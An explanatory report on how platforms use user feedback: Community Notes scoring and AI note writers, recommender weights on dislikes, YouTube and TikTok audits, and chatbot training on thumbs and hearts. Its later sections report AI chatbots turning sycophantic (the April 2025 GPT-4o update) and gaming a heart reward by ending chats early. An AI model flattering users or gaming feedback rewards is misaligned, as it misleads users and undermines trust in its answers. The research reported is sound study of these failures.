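Contributors to Community Notes can write a note explaining that a post is not misleading, but the scoring code prevents such notes from appearing, whatever their ratings. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the study, and raters called them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (61% of ratings against 50%). X stopped giving "not misleading" notes a status for some months in 2022, after raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It says it plans to make them eligible for helpful status eventually.

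If Community Notes allowed notes that confirm a claim, readers might take confirmation of one fact as an endorsement of the whole post. The present rule also has drawbacks. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. When most false posts have no note, readers who take the absence of a note as reassurance will often be misled. The rule also leaves readers who doubt a true post without help.

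### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, while only people decide which ones to display. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months. It searched the web and X for evidence and submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre all rated the AI notes higher on average, with the smallest difference among those on the right. But X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones.

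The difference was probably due to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote first and their notes collected more ratings. Because the algorithm pulls the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero, a late note can get a low score even if its raters like it. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

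AI writers have since become a major part of the system. According to Miller and colleagues, they helped increase the number of notes displayed each day by 86% in the year to September 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI writer, which uses versions of Grok, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, though its notes received only 22% of ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. X is also testing collaborative notes, which can go through several versions.

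X's note writer saves raters' time by predicting which posts are likely to get a displayed note, discarding weak drafts and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. This makes sense when ratings are scarce. But if raters neglect difficult or politically divisive claims, a system trained on their past decisions may learn to neglect them too.

X also used bridging to train a model, training one version of Grok on what contributors had found helpful. Helpfulness ratings then become a target for the model as well as a filter on its notes, and Goodhart's law predicts that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A model could learn to sound neutral and link to respectable sources more reliably than it learns to be right. Requiring approval from both sides should make partisan flattery less effective, but raters could still approve a confident mistake on an unfamiliar subject. Miller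 and colleagues measured how many notes raters approved, how quickly the notes appeared and how many people saw them. Repeating the vaccine accuracy check on AI-written notes would show whether accuracy has kept up.

### Similar schemes at other companies

Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a rule similar to X's, under which people who have disagreed in their past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Meta's formula differs from X's. It combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into one score, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). The notes appear only in the United States, and Meta's public *Helpful Community Notes* page lists around 50 from the past 24 hours. TikTok has a version called Footnotes, and YouTube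 has tested notes on videos.

Researchers know much more about X's scheme than about the others because X publishes both the algorithm and the data. Outsiders can refit the model, rerun the scoring and check which notes disappeared. Their results may not apply to a platform with different users or a different formula, so nobody can compare how well the schemes work until the other companies release similar data.

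Replacing professional fact-checkers with notes also carries a risk that X's results can't rule out. Zhao and Naaman, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that community fact-checks were faster than professional ones but tended to build on them when a subject was a common target of misinformation. If professional fact-checkers lose their funding, contributors may have fewer reliable sources to link to, and raters on opposite sides may have less evidence they can agree on.

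## Whether recommendation systems act on dislikes

Someone who dislikes a video usually can't tell whether the click changed anything, whereas raters on Community Notes can check what happened to a note. This matters most for dislikes meant mainly for the recommender, such as those that Bluesky announced in 2025 and X tested in 2026. Tests on YouTube and TikTok show that recommenders respond to negative feedback, sometimes strongly. How much they respond depends on which button people press and how persistently they press it. Many people don't know about the button that worked best in one of the tests.

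### How a recommender weighs a dislike

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$
\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, p_a
$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the predicted probability of action *a*, and *w<sub>a</sub>* is its weight, which is negative for actions such as reporting a post. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed.

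In the code that X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, according to Social Media Today. The negative weights were much larger, at −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, adds that each second a user was predicted to spend looking at a post had a weight of 0.004.

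Suppose that someone has marked a few celebrity videos "not interested" but tends to watch them to the end. The recommender has to choose between another celebrity video and a short news clip, and makes these predictions:

| Action | Weight | Celebrity video: prediction | Points | News clip: prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 60 seconds | 0.240 | 5 seconds | 0.020 |
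| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0.5% | −0.215 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Total | | | 0.050 | | 0.002 |

The celebrity video ranks above the news clip because of its viewing time, although the user is five times as likely to mark it "not interested". If another click raised that probability from 0.5% to 0.7%, the video's total would fall to −0.036, and it would rank below the news clip.

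A click therefore works indirectly, by changing the recommender's predictions. The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of past likes or reports, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Negative actions need large weights to have any influence because they are rare. A prediction that one X user will be uninterested also lowers the post mainly in that user's feed, whereas a downvote on Reddit lowers a post's score for everybody.

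X changes its weights often. By December 2026, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that tracks the code, the penalty for "not interested" had increased to −55.72 and the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. "Not interested" therefore weighed about 79 times as much as a like, down from about 86 times in August. X had also started labelling posts that push people to reply, so that it could ignore predicted replies when ranking them, though Mick could not confirm that this change was fully in effect. Goodhart's law would predict that authors write more of these posts once they know that replies earn points.

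Outsiders can't tell from the weights how much one click changes a prediction. Twitter left the trained models out of an earlier version of its code, released in 2023, so outsiders could not find out why a particular user saw a particular tweet, as Arvind Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He still thought the high weight on negative feedback was good news for users, who could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they didn't want. Researchers can test whether this works by pressing the buttons and recording what happens.

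### Facebook's angry reactions

A platform can also treat a negative reaction as a positive one. Using internal documents, Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's ranking algorithm began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. A user who clicked "angry" because they hated a post therefore promoted it as much as five users who liked it.

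In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook eventually set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active on the site as before. If that is right, promoting posts that made people angry had added little or no activity.

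Even a penalty in the right direction may be too small. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its algorithms judged to be bad, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's user controls. For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, chosen at random for each volunteer: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. For a control group, it sent nothing.

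The volunteers shared about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). That was too many to check by hand, so the researchers used a machine-learning model to judge how similar the later recommendations were to the videos people had rejected. The most effective control, "don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, as Engadget reported. "Not interested" prevented 11%.

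In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then used one method to try to remove the topic from its recommendations, up to 40 times. The researchers compared the top ten homepage recommendations before and after these attempts. Five accounts used each method for each topic, so every percentage for a topic is based on about 50 recommendations.

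"Not interested" was the best control in this test. On antitheism, for example, it cut the topic's share of the homepage from 42% to 2%, or from 21 recommendations to one. The average results differ sharply from Mozilla's for every control except "don't recommend channel":

| Control | Ricks and McCrosky: unwanted recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the homepage |
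|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |

The definition of "unwanted" is a likelier explanation for the different results than a change at YouTube. The automated accounts ran in August 2022, only two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, so YouTube probably hadn't changed much. Mozilla's measure depended on similarity to a rejected video, but someone who rejects a cooking video may dislike only the presenter. Other cooking videos can then count as failures even though the viewer is happy to see them. The automated accounts rejected everything on their topic, which gave YouTube much clearer evidence of what to remove.

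Repetition probably matters too. If each click removed 5% of the remaining videos on the topic, one click would hardly be noticeable, but 40 would remove 87%. The volunteers may also have kept watching videos like those they had rejected. Most presumably had long viewing histories that a few clicks could not outweigh, whereas the automated accounts had watched little except the 40 videos.

"Don't recommend channel" may have done about equally well in both tests because its purpose is narrower. In the automated test, it removed almost everything from the rejected channels, but videos on the same topic from other channels still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected to Mozilla's study on related grounds, saying the method ignored how the controls work.

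Disliking a recommended video may have worked poorly because the account had to open the video first, which YouTube could count as a sign of interest. None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Liu and colleagues think these recommendations depend mostly on the video being watched, so someone who wants to avoid a topic there may have to stop watching videos about it.

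The automated test is good evidence that YouTube's buttons affect its recommendations, but Mozilla's results are a better guide to what an ordinary viewer can expect. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to represent YouTube users by age and gender. About 94% knew about the dislike button, but 44% didn't know about "not interested", the best option. This is partly because of the design. Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject a recommendation when the button was clearly visible on the video.

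### TikTok and the problem of relapse

TikTok's "not interested" option is also hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether it works better than skipping. They trained accounts to get videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok. The copies started with the same history, so later differences in their feeds should have come mostly from how each one was used afterwards.

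In a first test on TikTok, the researchers had two accounts keep watching cooking videos, two skip them and two mark them "not interested". Across 400 videos, the accounts that kept watching got 122 about cooking, those that skipped got 64 and those that used the "not interested" button got 19. The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the viewing time.

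In ten of fifteen further runs on the three topics, using "not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had been skipping got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used "not interested", the topic returned in only five runs.

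Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the cooking videos back. Someone trying to give up gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment but not want more. A recommender can't easily distinguish these people by what they watch, so it could reasonably apply an explicit request to avoid a topic for longer than a preference inferred from skipping.

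Kaplan and colleagues warn that the controls may work less well for real users, who have several interests and are less persistent than a program. The results may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. It also found that small differences in how an automated account behaves could change the result, and that TikTok may not have taken explicit actions into account in some of the tests. A button may therefore seem useless in an audit because it failed to register the automated account's clicks.

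Most people use such buttons too rarely for a recommender to rely on them. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that in one set of viewing records, 96% of about 7,600 users reported fewer than one in every 100 videos they saw. Recommenders can also learn from skipped videos, which are far more common. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes an A/B test of a model that did this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. People who got the model's recommendations used the "reduce similar videos" button 0.25% less, and positive answers to a questionnaire rose by about 1%. The new model seems to have improved recommendations, but by too little for most users to notice.

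### Ranking by what people say they want

A recommender could respond to every dislike and still show people posts they don't want, because most unwanted posts never get a dislike. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues therefore asked users directly. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

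Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly better than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate an algorithm-chosen tweet higher than a chronological one about 52% of the time. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side.

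Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. An A/B test that measured only time spent would have counted that ranking as a success, even though users would have preferred different political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. They would also see fewer tweets from Republicans, so giving people what they ask for could narrow the range of views they see.

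Building this feed was easier than it would be on a real platform, because the researchers already had each person's answer about every tweet. A platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys or clicks. But it would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers captured their feeds at a single moment, before authors could adapt to a different ranking.

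Many tweets tied for a place in the third feed because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". Milli and colleagues first broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less of that hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. A platform could try the same rule, but it would then be choosing tweets partly by a judgement about what is good for public debate, as well as by what users had asked for.

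## User reactions as a training signal in deployed chatbots

A recommender uses reactions to choose among existing posts, but a chatbot's maker can use them to change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI and Meta have both published accounts of doing this with products used by millions of people. The reactions gave both companies information about what people liked, but training on them also rewarded habits that neither company wanted.

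### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

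OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past chats, and gave it more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

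Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose that the combined reward signals score an honest answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.25 points after one change and by 0.10 after two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

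Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its published account, OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The new thumbs reward may not explain everything, because the late-March version that OpenAI went back to was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also describes thumbs ratings as something that the company already used to shape the model's behaviour, so it isn't clear exactly how much was new in April. A comparison of two models that differed only in the thumbs reward would show how much it contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

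### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had built many candidate versions of the update and ran A/B tests of a handful of them on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts agree that the company gave more weight to good numbers from users than to the unease of some experts.

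User approval therefore failed both as a reward during training and as a test before launch. The two failures were linked, because OpenAI's trials also counted thumbs. The return rate was a weak safeguard, because people may also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy went against its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had developed such a test in 2022.

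It is less obvious why people in the trial liked a model that the public ridiculed within two days. Users in a small trial mostly saw their own conversations, whereas after the launch people could compare screenshots, and perhaps the compliments seemed less deserved once they saw that everybody was getting them. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, so the average user may have gone on liking the update.

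OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about a day. It then promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, offer interested users an early trial, and explain known limitations in release notes.

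OpenAI was vaguer about its plans for the thumbs themselves. It first said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say in either statement that it had stopped using thumbs as a reward, or how much they now counted. It also said it still watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

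The pressure to please users continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases can't establish how much the training contributed, and some happened outside the few days of the April update.

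### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A study at Meta avoids the main problem with the OpenAI case, where several things changed at once. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to one user reaction, then tested them on Meta AI users. They used user reactions because in ordinary RLHF, paid annotators judge answers by guidelines written by researchers, and annotators may not want what the public wants.

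The reaction was a heart, which a Meta AI user can add by holding a finger on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. People mostly gave them in companionable chats, after recommendations and when getting help with personal writing, often as a friendly way to end the conversation.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were a slightly better predictor of whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to an extra one in ten messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. An 8% increase in the odds turns a 30% chance of staying into about 32%. But people who already enjoy the chatbot will probably give more hearts and come back more, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

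Han and colleagues turned hearts into a reward by training a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many. The reward model takes up to ten turns of the conversation, including the latest answer, and estimates the chance that the answer will get a heart. Every message without a heart counts as a failure in the training data, although many users must have liked an answer without reacting to it. Even so, given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model rated the first higher 85% of the time.

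The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether the reward model could predict how users would react to a whole new chatbot. They took ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already compared in A/B tests, none of them trained directly to earn hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the reward model's scores for each one. The correlation between these averages and the changes in how often users gave hearts in the A/B tests was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high. Meta could use the score to reject a version that people would like less before releasing it to any users.

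### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then made the score a target as well as a filter. In each round of training, the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers adjusted the chatbot to write more answers like it. There were three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The results were as follows:

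| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The first row shows the 9.7% and 28% gains Meta reported from its live A/B test, which covered at least a million prompts for each version. Although these are large relative gains, the absolute changes are tiny. The 28% gain is 280 extra hearts per million messages, and it is not direct evidence about the 99.87% of messages that still had none. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as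 independent, but one user may leave several hearts.

Users can press thumbs-up more often without being more satisfied. Suppose users are happy with 9,000 of 10,000 answers. They press thumbs-up on 1% of those and thumbs-down on 5% of the rest. The company sees 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%, although users were happy with 90% of the answers. If a warmer tone then prompts users to press thumbs-up on 1.3% of the answers they like, approval rises to 70% even though users are no happier than before.

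Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, but a percentage of a reward score has no clear meaning, because only the differences between scores matter. In the standard formula for reward models, the higher weight's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. For the lower weight, it is about 52%. Most users might not notice the difference in a single answer, but the chatbot would be giving everyone slightly worse answers to get hearts from a few users.

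The reward model's score still predicted hearts after the researchers had trained the chatbot to raise it. The average score rose by about 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, close to the actual gains in hearts given the margins of error. Goodhart's law applied to the hearts instead, because more hearts no longer went with more helpful answers.

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and this timing affected what the chatbot learned. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because satisfied users said goodbye, the chatbot said goodbye back, and the users added a heart. The reward model could not detect that the satisfaction came first. The chatbot began to end conversations early with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish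 several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, presumably because a question keeps the conversation open.

The reward model also gave proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only a little, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward, which mostly compensated. The share of unsafe answers rose by a little over one percentage point, and rose no further when the researchers tripled the weight on hearts.

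Accuracy is a bigger worry, because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was useful mainly for tone. After training, the chatbot was more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and users gave it hearts more often, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers preferred the version with the lower weight. They suggested that a future version should earn credit for hearts only when its answer is already helpful, so that a charming tone could not make up for a bad answer.

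### Why another Meta team kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

A second group at Meta had more experience with how user reactions change a chatbot over time, and trusted those reactions less. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie, Guan and colleagues developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which they describe in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). Their goal was engagement, so they had a strong reason to use whatever users responded to.

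For each new version, the team collected conversations, trained reward models on them, used the reward models to train the chatbot, and ran a week-long A/B test. They measured breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth, which is how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

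The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, and whether the user replied within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward about which version was better. Thumbs therefore worked reasonably well as a measure, but they had several faults as a reward.

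One fault of thumbs ratings is that they come late. If someone asks for help planning a trip and the chatbot first asks about the budget, the user answers and gives a thumbs-up only to the finished plan. A model trained on these ratings learns to score questions low and long, concrete answers high. A chatbot trained to score well with that model will skip the question and guess the budget. Thumbs also cluster at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights, so pleasantries and flattery get credit for whatever went well earlier. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and the hearts that Han and colleagues studied had the same fault.

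The mix of positive and negative ratings also varies with what people are doing. Suppose that 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive and 60% in image generation, with the same number of ratings for each. A reward model that used only the topic, and ignored the quality of the answer, would still seem fairly accurate, ranking a liked answer above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Hearts were also concentrated in certain topics, so some of the 85% accuracy in the other Meta study may have come from recognising the kind of conversation. The comparison of ten chatbots doesn't have this problem, because they all answered the same prompts. Similarly, the thumbs models gave too much weight to how happy the user had sounded in earlier turns, which the latest answer can't change.

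The other reason for caution was the failure of version 12. The team's reward model rated its answers to public users above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model overrated. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most earlier versions, and the team changed its annotation guidelines to reduce them.

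Nie and colleagues don't report using thumbs to train version 12, so its failure is evidence against optimizing too hard for any reward model's score, not against thumbs specifically. But the failure made them less willing to optimize hard for a signal with known faults. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

They used the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation in a more limited way, to help select training examples. The chatbot writes several candidate answers to a prompt, and the reward models rank them, with the thumbs-up prediction as one of the scores. The best answer becomes a training example if it scores high enough. Direct reinforcement learning would instead keep changing the chatbot to raise the prediction itself.

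A simple calculation shows why ranking is safer. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a needless goodbye, and that the thumbs model always scores those answers highest. If it alone picks the best of four candidates, about 8% of the chosen answers will contain a goodbye, which is too many but far fewer than all of them. This protection weakens with repetition. If the chatbot learns to match the chosen answers and the process starts again, the share rises to 28% in the second round and 73% in the third. Meta AI learned to say "bye" through a repeated choice among four answers, with hearts as only part of the reward. The safety of ranking therefore depends on using it sparingly, balancing it with other scores, and running fresh checks between rounds.

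A chatbot's bad habits can also be hard to remove. Nie and colleagues stripped the emojis from everything their reward model read, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating its own earlier messages in the training conversations. They had to clean up those conversations as well.

### People who rate a chatbot highly while it misleads them

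Flattery and needless goodbyes are easy to spot, but harm to the user is harder to detect in ratings, especially if the user doesn't notice it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harm in more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier picked out conversations that could give someone a distorted picture of reality, lead them to hand over a moral judgement, or leave a personal decision to the chatbot. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

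Users gave all three kinds of conversation a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers then looked at the smaller number of conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and regretted it, but still above average when users had come to believe something false. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have recognised, but a user who has been persuaded of a falsehood may be grateful for it.

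The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate it generously whatever it tells them. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate conversations are not a representative sample of users, and that the sample changes over time. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about basic mistakes, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. If a company trains on ratings year after year, its reward could shift towards those conversations even if users' tastes stayed the same.

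The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's usual kind of reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, has the same weakness. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 made-up prompts that invited this sort of harm, then checked which answers the reward model preferred. Choosing its favourites barely changed the share of harmful answers. A more carefully trained reward model seems not to copy the bias in the raw ratings, but it does little to correct it. The AI grader that labelled the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

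### What company reports can't show

Meta's trials are randomised experiments on real users, so they are stronger evidence than most of the research on how authors respond to downvotes. The comparison of three weights is particularly useful because the versions were otherwise trained identically. Only companies can run such trials, and to their credit, all three reports describe failures in some detail.

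But the trials measured reactions and use, which often differ from what a user needs from a chatbot. None of them checked whether people ended up better informed or made better decisions. On one of the standard ability tests that Nie and colleagues ran, a set of hard maths problems, their seventh version scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model they started from. That version had gone through many kinds of training for social chat, so we can't tell whether training on user reactions caused the drop. A week-long trial is also too short to show whether people tire of a cheerful tone or come to depend on it.

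Outsiders can't check the figures either. Meta removed the actual rates of heart reactions from its comparison of ten chatbots, and reports engagement only as percentage changes. OpenAI published no figures for how sycophantic the April update was or how well it did in the trial.

The three reports show how training on user reactions can go wrong, but not how often it does, because the published cases may not be typical. A company whose model worked well after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might keep the method secret, and a company whose model became slightly more flattering might never notice. OpenAI explained what had happened because the public had already seen the problem.

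### Reactions in 2026: finding test cases and training on behaviour

Disclosures from 2026 suggest that companies have found a safer way to use feedback, by collecting difficult cases for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Individual claims by GPT-5.5, released that April, were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each answer. OpenAI used the flags to choose conversations but based the score on whether the claims were true, so a model can't improve its score by making people less inclined to complain. The method still misses errors that no user noticed.

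Anthropic described a similar method the same month for reducing sycophancy in relationship advice. It trained Claude on invented scenarios based on the ways people push back against an unwelcome answer. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic then tested the new model on real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button. Users supplied the hard cases, but the reward came from Claude's grades rather than users' approval, so the result depends on how well one copy of Claude can judge another.

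These documents cover particular tests and don't rule out other uses of feedback. OpenAI's system card also lists information from users as a source of GPT-5.5's training data, but doesn't specify whether that includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone in the opposite direction and trains its Composer model on its users' behaviour, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company turns signals such as whether a user keeps the model's edits into rewards, and can release a retrained version about every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

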